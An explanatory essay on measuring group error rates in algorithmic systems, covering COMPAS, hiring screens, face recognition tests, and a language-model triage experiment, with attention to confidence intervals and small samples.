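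Carnegie Mellon University's *After-class exercise for lecture 15* (2022) gives such a table for the violence score, with a threshold of 6. Among 355 Hispanic arrestees, the score was 83% accurate, about the same as for White arrestees. But it missed 28 of the 35 who were later arrested for a violent offence, an FNR of 80% (64% to 90%). The FNR for White arrestees was 71%, and the interval for the gap runs from −8 to 22 points. The data show that the score missed most violent reoffending among Hispanic arrestees, but they do not show that it did worse for them than for White arrestees. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a law review article devoted to Hispanic defendants, had already reported evidence of disparate impact on them.

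The 18 Native American defendants are too few for precise estimates of error rates. At the overall base rate, about eight of them would have reoffended. If COMPAS had missed two of those eight, the 95% Wilson interval for the false negative rate would run from 7% to 59%, which includes both the 28% rate for Black defendants and the 48% rate for White defendants.

The selection rate uses everyone in the group, so it can be estimated a little better. *Measuring Group Fairness*, a programming tutorial, calculates it on a stricter selection of 6,172 defendants, which leaves 11 Native American and 31 Asian people:

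| | Flagged | Tutorial's bootstrap interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | 8 of 11 = 73% | 49% to 100% | 43% to 90% |
| Asian | 7 of 31 = 23% | 8% to 36% | 11% to 40% |
| White | 696 of 2,103 = 33% | 32% to 35% | 31% to 35% |

COMPAS appears to have flagged Native American defendants more often than White defendants, even though the sample included only 11 Native American defendants. If their true rate were 33%, eight or more of the 11 would be flagged in fewer than 1% of samples. However, their rate was the highest of six, so the evidence is weaker than that probability suggests. A high selection rate also doesn't show that the flags were wrong.

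An auditor who searches for the most extreme group can account for the search by repeating it on shuffled data. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) scans combinations of attributes for the subgroup with the strongest evidence of bias against a protected class. It then shuffles the class-membership labels many times, rerunning the entire scan and recording the highest score each time. The original finding counts as significant only if its score exceeds 95% of those maximum scores. A shortcut keeps the search manageable: for an attribute with four values, the scan needs to score at most 7 of the 15 possible subsets.

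According to the tutorial, merging the Asian and Native American groups makes sense only if the two face similar discrimination. Aequitas can leave out groups below a chosen size. Its demonstration sets the minimum at 5% of the data, which removes both groups from the chart. Showing them with their intervals would be more honest, because readers would see that nobody knows how well COMPAS works for these groups.

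### A data error that left the error rates alone

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) was the first paper to report a serious mistake in ProPublica's file, which researchers had used for three years. Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the defendants by screening date. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so defendants screened after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped those who had not reoffended, but wrongly kept the 998 who had.

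Removing them lowers the two-year base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers the PPV, from 61% to just over 52% by the published counts, because the flagged group loses reoffenders but keeps all its false positives.

Removing the extra reoffenders did not change the FPR, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. It had almost no effect on the FNR, since COMPAS had flagged 62% of the extra reoffenders and 63% of the others, according to Barenstein. Accuracy also changed little, even with a smaller share of reoffenders, because COMPAS was right about 63% of reoffenders and 68% of everyone else.

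The error therefore distorted the metric that Northpointe preferred more than the ones that ProPublica emphasised. This was partly luck, because the FNR would also have been wrong if the 998 extra people had been mostly low scorers. Other mistakes in the same file can distort the FPRs. ProPublica checked 400 random matches between scores and criminal records and found that 3.75% were wrong, and a wrong match can make a reoffender look like a false positive.

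### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators compare selection rates using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, hence the name "four-fifths rule". Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply it together with a significance test. If the two groups have selection rates s₁ and s₂ and numbers of applicants n₁ and n₂, and p̂ is the selection rate of both groups combined, the test statistic is

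z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

They count a position as having adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and z, taken as a positive number, is at least 1.96. Three invented positions show how the conditions work together:

| Selected | Impact ratio (95% interval) | z | Adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 of 400 White, 45 of 100 Black | 0.75 (0.60 to 0.94) | 2.7 | Yes |
| 48 of 80 White, 9 of 20 Black | 0.75 (0.45 to 1.26) | 1.2 | No |
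| 2,400 of 4,000 White, 500 of 1,000 Black | 0.83 (0.78 to 0.89) | 5.7 | No |

The second employer has the same selection rates as the first, but the test does not detect a disparity, only because the employer had fewer applicants. The test would not detect one until the number of Black applicants selected fell from nine to seven, for a ratio of 0.58. The test clearly detects the third employer's disparity, but that disparity is within the tolerance.

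The 0.8 threshold works like a decision margin, but the test checks only whether the two rates differ, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8. The first employer's interval includes 0.8, so its result would be inconclusive under the three-verdict scheme used earlier for gaps. The rule is also lenient when an employer selects nearly everyone. Selection rates of 98% and 79% give a ratio of 0.81, which passes, although the second group is rejected more than ten times as often.

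### Hiring models tested one position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database, based on how they played the games. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants, and employers rarely considered the rest.

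Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so every group passes. Researchers from pymetrics had reported a similar result earlier.

But US guidelines concern discrimination in a particular job. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a vendor could recommend only men for posts as doctors and only women for posts as nurses, and still show equal rates overall. They therefore tested each position separately, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% because they were running hundreds of tests:

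| Applicants | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction removes most of the findings for Hispanic applicants but leaves more than half of those for Black and Asian applicants. The expected number of false alarms among the 82 positions is only about four. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these jobs at the same rate as the group with the highest selection rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

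Grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of this. Among the occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had impact ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Each ratio was based on at most ten positions.

These results occurred even though pymetrics tried to prevent them. It aimed to remove bias from each model before use, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that seven models had been constrained this way during training. But a model that meets a constraint on its training data may not meet it for the people who apply later.

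### Missing applicants and missing outcomes

The analysis leaves out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. Even at 30, the test has almost no power. If such a position drew the same mix of people as the whole dataset, about three of the 30 would be Black and 11 White. Suppose the model recommended six of the White applicants and rejected all three Black ones. The impact ratio would be zero, but z would be only 1.7, so the position would count as having no adverse impact. The 10.6% is the share of tested positions where the data were strong enough to show a problem, and the test may have missed adverse impact in some of the other 89.4%.

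About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect to undercount adverse impact as a result, because some positions drop out of the analysis and some affected applicants go uncounted. That is reasonable for the totals, but for any single position, the missing data could make the ratio too high or too low. For example, if Black applicants who reported their race were recommended less often than Black applicants who didn't, the measured disparity would be too large.

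A more basic limitation is that the impact ratio compares selection rates, not error rates. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of them suitable, and the model recommends 50 people from each. It picks 45 of the suitable applicants in the first group but only 25 in the second. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but the model has rejected 10% of suitable applicants in one group and 50% in the other. A low ratio also doesn't prove that the rejected applicants were suitable. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict job performance, and the models learned to recognise resemblance to current staff, which is different from being good at the work.

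Some harm also accumulates across positions, which an impact ratio for each job would not reveal. Among people who applied to ten positions, the model rejected 4% for all ten, more than if its decisions had been independent. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

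### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Pooled figures also looked reassuring in *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026), an audit of about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service. The records cover 2017 to 2022, and each pairs a candidate with a vacancy. The agency's staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, review the results and send a shortlist to the employer.

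Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists show a different pattern:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

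The gap shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but the overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would narrow any gap measured in points. The impact ratio is a better measure of the change. Assuming women and men each accounted for half the records, it rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so there was probably some real improvement.

The smallest gender group, non-binary candidates and those listed as "Other", had 285 records. Staff shortlisted 10 of them (3.51%), compared with 11.89% of men. Galdón-Clavell calls the result indicative because the sample is small. The ratio of the two rates is 0.30, and the logarithmic method gives a confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.54, so even the upper limit is far below 0.8.

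That interval treats the 285 records as independent, although one candidate can appear in several. If the records came from 50 people and the intraclass correlation were 0.1, the interval would widen to about 0.14 to 0.62. Sampling error therefore probably doesn't explain the whole disparity. Differences in qualifications might explain some of it, but the dataset doesn't record them.

The audit also reports that no non-binary candidate was forwarded to an employer, but this is much weaker evidence of a disparity than the previous finding. Only 0.518% of records for Spanish candidates reached that stage. At that rate, the 285 records for non-binary candidates would include no forwarded candidates about 23% of the time.

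The figures for candidates from outside the EU show why every rate needs its denominator. The audit reports a forwarding rate of 0.077% for this group and a group size of 242. Even one forwarded candidate out of 242 would be 0.41%, so the two figures cannot refer to the same set of records. No confidence interval for the rate can be trusted until this mismatch is resolved.

The dataset had no records of people aged 55 and over, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records. No statistical method can estimate a rate for a group with no data, so an auditor has to compare the records with the population they are supposed to cover.

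Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the platform from those of the staff. TalentClue lets users filter by sex and age, but the agency did not record which filters they used, and the vendor did not disclose how it ranks candidates. Employers did not report back on the people they interviewed, so the audit has no error rates.

### Fraud models and the people nobody investigates

Models that look for welfare fraud create a different gap in the records. Agencies usually investigate only the people a model flags, so they learn about its false positives but not its false negatives. Legal challenges can succeed without data on either kind of error. Galdón-Clavell notes that in 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a system for detecting possible welfare fraud, on the basis of the European Convention on Human Rights. When the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the childcare-benefit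 model, it did compare four-cell tables of true and false positives and negatives, which require some knowledge of fraud among people the model did not flag.

Suppose a model flags 500 of a group's 10,000 claimants, and investigators confirm fraud in 100 cases, so the PPV is 20%. The agency then investigates a random 200 of the 9,500 unflagged claimants and finds four cases of fraud. That implies about 190 missed cases among the unflagged claimants, with a Wilson interval of 74 to 478.

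| | Estimate | Range from the sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 400 of 9,710 = 4.1% | 4.1% to 4.2% |
| FNR | 190 of 290 = 66% | 43% to 83% |

The FNR remains very uncertain, but the FPR hardly depends on the sample, because nearly all unflagged claimants are honest whichever limit is right. False positives are also the errors that harm claimants, who may lose their benefits during an investigation. If fraud is rare and investigators check everyone the model flags, an agency can estimate each group's FPR quite well from its existing case files. Comparing FPRs between groups still assumes that investigators judge every group by the same standard. If they are quicker to call an honest mistake fraud in one group, they will record some of that group's false positives as true positives, and its estimated FPR will be too low.

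## Controlled tests that vary the person or the computation

Agencies can audit a model only on the people in their records, but in a controlled test the auditor chooses the model's inputs. The auditor can recruit similar numbers of people from every group, so that a minority doesn't make up a small part of the data. The auditor can also change one detail of a case, such as the patient's race, and hold the rest fixed, so that any consistent change in the output must come from that detail. A third option is to keep every case the same and change how the computer does the arithmetic.

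### A balanced set of faces

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set for face analysis (IJB-A) and 86.2% of another (Adience), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They classified the faces as lighter- or darker-skinned using the dermatological Fitzpatrick scale.

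Overall accuracy was 93.7% for Microsoft's program, 90.0% for Face++ and 87.9% for IBM's. The errors fell very unevenly:

| | Photographs | IBM error rate | Wilson interval | Microsoft error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 34.7% | 29% to 41% | 20.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 12.0% | 9% to 16% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 7.1% | 5% to 11% | 1.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.3% | 0.05% to 1.5% | 0.0% |

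With several hundred photographs per group, sampling error can't explain a gap of 34 percentage points. The older test sets would have made the problem harder to see. IBM's program was wrong about 3.2% of lighter-skinned people and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, so with Adience's mix of skin types its overall accuracy would have been about 94% instead of 88%.

Balanced groups can still differ in other ways. Most of the darker-skinned people in the set sat in African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned people in European ones, so any difference in how those parliaments take their portraits would also affect the comparison.

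### False matches in US government tests

Police and border agencies use face recognition for a different task, establishing who someone is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms for checking whether two photographs show the same person. An algorithm's false match rate is the share of photograph pairs showing different people that it classifies as matches.

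*FRTE Demographics* describes NIST's current method, which sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. NIST then measures the rate in each of 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Each comparison pairs high-quality portraits of two different people from the same group. False matches still occur with such photographs because they arise mainly from similar facial anatomy. Missed matches depend more on image quality, and bad lighting alone can produce a difference between groups.

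The threshold fixes only the average, so individual groups can be far from it. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an example from NIST's 2019 tests in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These rates were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for White men, which was therefore about 0.01%. The trade association stresses that all three rates are at most 0.1%. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that such differences remained in the September 2026 results.

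Small false match rates matter more when the police search a large database. If a search compares one face with 10,000 photographs of other people, and each comparison is independent, a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 gives a 26% chance of at least one false match. At ten times that rate, the chance is 95%. NIST warns that group differences grow in such searches if the database contains many people from the affected group, although some algorithms don't search by making separate comparisons.

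NIST's summary table for false matches lists the best and worst groups and the ratio between them, but no confidence intervals. With a million independent comparisons in each of 50 groups and no real differences, chance alone would make the worst rate more than twice the best. The ratio is also undefined if any group has no false matches, because the denominator is then zero. NIST's 2019 tests used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, far more data than most auditors have, so sampling error can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference between large groups. It could still affect the ranking of algorithms with similar ratios.

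### British police tests with 401 volunteers

British police use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to search the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month, through some 19 million photographs taken of people at police stations. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the test results.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match above the similarity threshold was a false positive.

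| | Volunteers | FPR at 0.85 | FPR at 0.80 (standard error) | FPR at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 1.2% | 9.9% (2.6) | 38.5% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.0% | 0.4% (0.3) | 6.2% |
| Asian women | 53 | 0.0% | 3.0% (0.9) | 20.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 0.4% | 5.3% (2.2) | 15.8% |
| White women | 82 | 0.0% | 0.1% (0.1) | 3.2% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0% (0.0) | 1.6% |
| Everyone | 401 | 0.2% | 2.7% (0.5) | 13.1% |

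At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate was 2.7%, but the rate was nearly 10% for Black women and only 0.4% for Black men. That gap is 9.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 4 to 15. Comparing Black people with White people would miss much of this pattern.

The interval for Black women is about 5% to 15%. Treating their roughly 590 searches as independent would give 8% to 13%, which is too narrow because each woman supplied about ten photographs.

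Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the algorithm then failed to find 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 9% of the White volunteers and 2% of the Asian volunteers.

In these searches, a false positive harms the person in the database who is wrongly matched, not the unknown person in the submitted image. Most false matches are to people in the same demographic group as the person in the image.

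### "Equitable" with no errors, or with seven

The Home Office responded to these results by buying a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the same volunteers. At thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and matched nobody who wasn't. The laboratory concluded that performance didn't vary between groups and judged the algorithm equitable at these thresholds. It gave no upper limit for the error rate in any group.

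None of the 60 Black women had a false match, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of Black women who would have at least one in a similar set of photographs runs from 0% to 6%. For the 86 White men, the upper limit is about 4%. The groups' true rates could easily differ within those limits.

The threshold range also came from the test data. The highest score for two different people was 3,051 and the lowest for two photographs of the same person was 3,981, so any threshold between them would produce no errors on these photographs. An independent check would apply the chosen threshold to photographs of new people. At a lower threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, but the variation across the six groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

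The size of the database also affects the false positive rate. Even if all 3,914 searches were independent, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true rate of 0.09%. The laboratory assumes elsewhere that small false positive rates grow in proportion to the number of photographs searched. On that assumption, the rate could be as high as about 10% in a database of 19 million.

The latest of these tests concerns live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reuses video from 2022 in which 401 volunteers each walked past police cameras in London or Cardiff about ten times. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised 89% of volunteers who were on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 180,000,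 it raised seven false alerts about volunteers who weren't on the list.

Those seven alerts involved only three people. The published average of 0.83% for the 60 Black women came from five false alerts in one woman's ten walks. One Asian man and one Black man had one alert each. For White women and White men, the laboratory reported a rate of 0.00% with a standard error of 0.00%, which implies false certainty, as the Wald formula does when no errors are observed.

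The laboratory judged the software equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but it acknowledged that there were too few alerts to reveal group differences. At a threshold of 50, ten people had false alerts, the differences were significant, and the laboratory judged the software not equitable for a watchlist of 18,000.

Raising the threshold protects people by cutting false alerts in every group. The College of Policing suggests a false alert rate below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. For a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55, scaling down the result for Black women gives about 0.08%, which meets that standard, but adding two standard errors raises the figure to 0.25%, which does not. It would be more accurate to say that the system has not yet been shown to meet the standard for Black women than to call it "equitable".

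### Changing only the patient's stated race

Even balanced groups contain different people. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing one word in a written case and comparing the results for the two versions. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) used this design to test teams of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care.

They wrote 120 short case descriptions from real emergency department records. Each had five versions: four that gave the patient's race as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and one that didn't mention it. The rest of the text was identical. The experiment then ran in four steps:

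1. Five copies of the same language model each read the case and assigned a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, along with decisions about tests, admission and painkillers.
2. The copies saw some of their colleagues' answers and revised their own, twice. In one arrangement every copy saw all the others, in another they formed a ring or a chain, and in a fourth they communicated through a central member.
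3. A final call to the model combined the five answers into the team's decision.
4. Wang and colleagues compared the decisions for different versions of the same patient.

Each of the five models ran three times in each of the four arrangements. In all 20 combinations, the teams gave the Black version more urgent care on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 triage levels. A gap of 0.05 means that changing "White" to "Black" would move a net five of every 100 patients up one level.

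Wang and colleagues report the range of results over the three runs but no confidence intervals. The runs reuse the same 120 cases, so their range doesn't show how much the gap might change with other patients. The intervals below are deliberately cautious, treating the 360 pairs of decisions in each combination as only 120 independent pairs, as if the three runs always agreed.

| Team | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Gap in levels (95% interval) |
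|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, everyone sees everyone | 35 | 10 | 0.069 (0.01 to 0.13) |
| Llama, chain | 22 | 0 | 0.061 (0.02 to 0.10) |
| Mistral, ring | 20 | 13 | 0.019 (−0.03 to 0.07) |

The third result is inconclusive by itself. All 20 combinations agree, which strengthens the case for a real effect, but because they share the same patients, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between 20 separate experiments would be.

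An ordinary accuracy audit would probably have missed this, because on the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, each model's average error differed by at most 0.034 levels between the Black and White versions. The models' explanations didn't reveal the effect either. In a further run with two models, the team's decision differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

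Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing race from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels in either direction, because the gap was already present in the earlier answers. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the case before any copy read it eliminates the gap by design, although real patients' records may contain other clues to race.

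Wang and colleagues point out that unnecessary urgency uses up limited emergency care and can lead to harmful tests and admissions, so more urgent care isn't necessarily an advantage for Black patients. The experiment isolates the effect of a written label, so it can't show how these systems would treat real Black and White patients, whose symptoms, histories and notes may also differ.

### Changing only the arithmetic

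A model's decisions can also depend on the computer that runs it, because different chips and software settings round numbers differently. If a person's score is very close to the threshold, this difference can change whether the model selects them. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) measures how often this changes the result of a fairness audit.

The audits used public data on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. They covered small conventional models and two language models with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. Each audit kept the same records, threshold and trained model. A model passed the first test if the gap in selection rates was at most 5 percentage points. The second test applied the same limit to the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates.

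Changing only the precision of the arithmetic had little effect. A common faster setting changed 41 of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions on one type of chip and 39 on another, and the people affected only partly overlapped. No verdict changed in the planned tests. When Zhang and Chu added survey weights, one gap moved from 4.999 to 5.01 points, which changed the verdict from pass to fail.

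Companies often save money by also compressing the model, for example by storing its numbers in 8 bits. Those configurations changed far more decisions, up to 4.1% of the smaller language model's decisions on hospital readmission. They also changed some verdicts:

| 95% sampling interval for the gap | Verdicts | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the 5-point limit | 17 | 6 |
| Excludes the 5-point limit | 43 | 0 |

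These counts cover the smaller language model and two of the conventional models. Zhang and Chu thought of the split only after seeing the results. They then fixed the rule in advance for the larger language model and found the same pattern, with 2 of 5 verdicts changing in the first category and none of 15 in the second.

Both changes for the larger model occurred in its audit of employment predictions by sex:

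| Configuration | Selected | Gap in selection rates | Larger gap in true or false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 44.7% | 5.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 8-bit | 54.4% | 4.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 8-bit, selecting the same number as full precision | 44.7% | 5.4 points | 4.8 points |

The full-precision model failed both tests and the 8-bit version passed both. But the 8-bit version also selected many more people, and when Zhang and Chu held the number selected fixed, it failed the first test. They conclude that the results don't show that the 8-bit version is fairer.

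The sampling intervals for the full-precision gaps were 4.3 to 7.0 points and 3.3 to 7.0 points. Reporting these intervals beside the verdicts would have shown that both failures were uncertain. Under the three-verdict scheme for gaps, both results would be inconclusive, so a reader would have less reason to treat a switch from fail to pass as progress. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" makes a difference of a fraction of a point look like a change in the model's fairness.

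The interval measures sampling error, not the effects of rounding or compression, so it cannot rule out such changes. It works as a warning mainly because a small change from any cause can push a gap across a nearby limit. The 17 verdicts closest to the limit also included all six that changed. Zhang and Chu later explored another threshold, where an 8-bit configuration reversed a failure even though its interval, 6.5 to 8.1 points, excluded the limit. They recommend that auditors declare in advance which computing configurations they will test, and report the range of results across them separately from the sampling interval. If a company will run the compressed version, the auditor needs to test it.

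### From the test to the street

A balanced test measures each group's error rate. The number of people harmed in each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated this effect in its test of the Cognitec algorithm. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each combination of sex and ethnicity, Black women made up 37% of the people falsely returned as the best match and White men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%. Black women were still heavily overrepresented, because they account for about 1% of those arrests and White men for 69%.

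Test photographs may also be easier than real ones. The volunteers' faces were in focus and large in the frame, while the police often submit images from security cameras and doorbells. University of Cambridge researchers ran a field test of Essex Police's system, which Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* identifies as Corsight's. Vibe 107.6's *Essex police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that they recruited nearly 200 people for one of the force's deployments, and that the cameras correctly identified only about half of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test of Corsight software. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other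 ethnic groups. The force believes that a software update has fixed the problem. The software version, settings and conditions may have differed between the two tests, so the different results don't show that either test was wrong.

Ordinary deployments have the opposite weakness, because nobody knows who should have been recognised. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial in which rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. One false match is too few to compare groups, and the police can't tell how many wanted people the cameras missed unless they know from another source which wanted people walked past.

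The Home Office relies on trained staff to review every match and treats matches as leads, not evidence. The laboratory's tests don't include this review. According to press coverage summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a police inspectorate's November 2026 report found that some investigators didn't know that a match wasn't evidence, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. If officers caught 99% of false matches for one group and 90% for another, they would pursue ten times as many innocent people in the second group for the same number of searches, even if the algorithm's false positive rates were equal.

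## Surveys of what studies and institutions report

Most audits described so far come from people who were looking for group errors. Surveys of published papers, hospitals and employers give a better idea of ordinary practice. But they count only what authors wrote or respondents said, so they miss checks that people ran but never reported.

### Fairness metrics in clinical research

Matos and colleagues searched five databases for English-language work on fairness in clinical prediction models, published between January 2014 and October 2024. They screened 820 records and kept 19, then found another 23 by checking reference lists. The 42 papers contained 63 fairness metrics. Researchers had designed only 19 of these for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures whether a model leads to better decisions.

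The review reports that such metrics rarely come with confidence intervals, and that the literature largely ignores how many people a fairness evaluation needs. It gives no count for either finding. It also can't show what share of all prediction studies compare groups, because it included only papers that propose, define or apply a fairness metric. Researchers who write such papers probably pay more attention to groups than most, so confidence intervals for group results may be even rarer in other prediction studies.

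Matos and colleagues advise against comparing groups' overall accuracy for two reasons besides its equal treatment of missed cases and false alarms. Accuracy depends on the threshold, which researchers often choose arbitrarily. It is also an "improper" metric, meaning a flawed model can score higher than a sound one. In the screening example, accuracy is about 89% for both the minority group and everyone else. If staff raised the threshold until the model flagged nobody, accuracy would rise to 95% for the minority and fall to 88% for the others. An auditor would then report a gap of almost 7 points in the minority's favour, although the model would miss every sick patient in both groups.

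Researchers still use the metric. In one of the review's examples, a ten-year study of surgery on US veterans, the gap in a pneumonia model's accuracy between Black and White patients grew over time. The gap alone doesn't show whether the model missed more pneumonia in Black patients or raised more false alarms about them.

Two narrower reviews give counts. *Artificial intelligence for patent ductus arteriosus* (Long, Uden and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies of AI for a heart condition in newborns, none of which evaluated fairness. Most had fewer than 500 patients, so any group results would have been very uncertain. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies published between January 2018 and June 2024, of which about 17 (14%) addressed bias. The share that reported error rates by group could be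 lower, since a paper can address bias without measuring it. Neither review covers enough of medicine to give a rate for clinical prediction as a whole.

### Intervals in medical imaging papers

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) report in *Confidence intervals uncovered* that medical imaging accounts for more than 530 of the first 692 AI health care products that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. Of the 730 papers published at MICCAI 2023, a medical imaging conference, they examined all 221 on segmentation, in which software outlines organs or tumours. Two people read each paper independently, and three others settled disagreements.

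More than half of the papers (54.8%) did not report how much performance varied, and only one gave confidence intervals. Yet 83% claimed to outperform the best existing methods. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) also covers the conference's classification papers. Of those that reported any uncertainty, 12% gave confidence intervals. More than half of the conference's papers reported no uncertainty, so the share of all classification papers with confidence intervals is probably below 6%.

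These counts cover overall performance, not group results, but a paper that reports no confidence interval for all its patients is unlikely to report one for a subgroup such as women over 80.

Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated what the missing intervals would have looked like. Segmentation papers usually report the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the software's outline overlaps with an expert's. The estimate took three steps:

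1. They used the results of 19 models in an earlier competition to fit a curve that predicts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean.
2. They checked the curve against results from 56 other competitions.
3. They applied it to the 77 papers that gave enough information, and computed a 95% interval for each paper's best method.

The median confidence interval was 0.03 wide, while the median difference between the best and second-best methods was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the second-best method's average fell inside the best method's interval. This doesn't prove that the two methods perform equally well, because researchers usually test both on the same images, and comparing the paired scores could detect a smaller difference. Christodoulou and colleagues treat the reliability of an average and the superiority of a method as separate questions.

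Confidence intervals for groups would be much wider than those for the whole test set. If Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.11, a test set of 200 images gives an interval about 0.03 wide. A group with 20 of those images would have an interval about 0.10 wide.

Some authors don't think intervals apply to their work. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a report on NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which authors considered error bars inapplicable to 36% of papers.

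### What hospitals say they test

The main evidence on US hospitals is a yearly American Hospital Association survey, which a hospital's chief information officer typically fills in. A brief from ONC, the federal health technology office, gives the answers of hospitals that used predictive AI (1,696 in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
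| Tested some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |

The share of hospitals that test for bias therefore depends on what counts as testing. A University of Minnesota summary of a study using the 2023 data put it at 44%, which matches the share that tested all or most of their models. Including hospitals that tested only some or a few raises it to 73%. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, cited earlier for the 44%, gives the wrong denominator, 2,425 hospitals, which is the number that answered the question about using predictive AI. The correct denominator is the number that used such models, which MedTech Dive, reporting on the same study, puts at 1,696.

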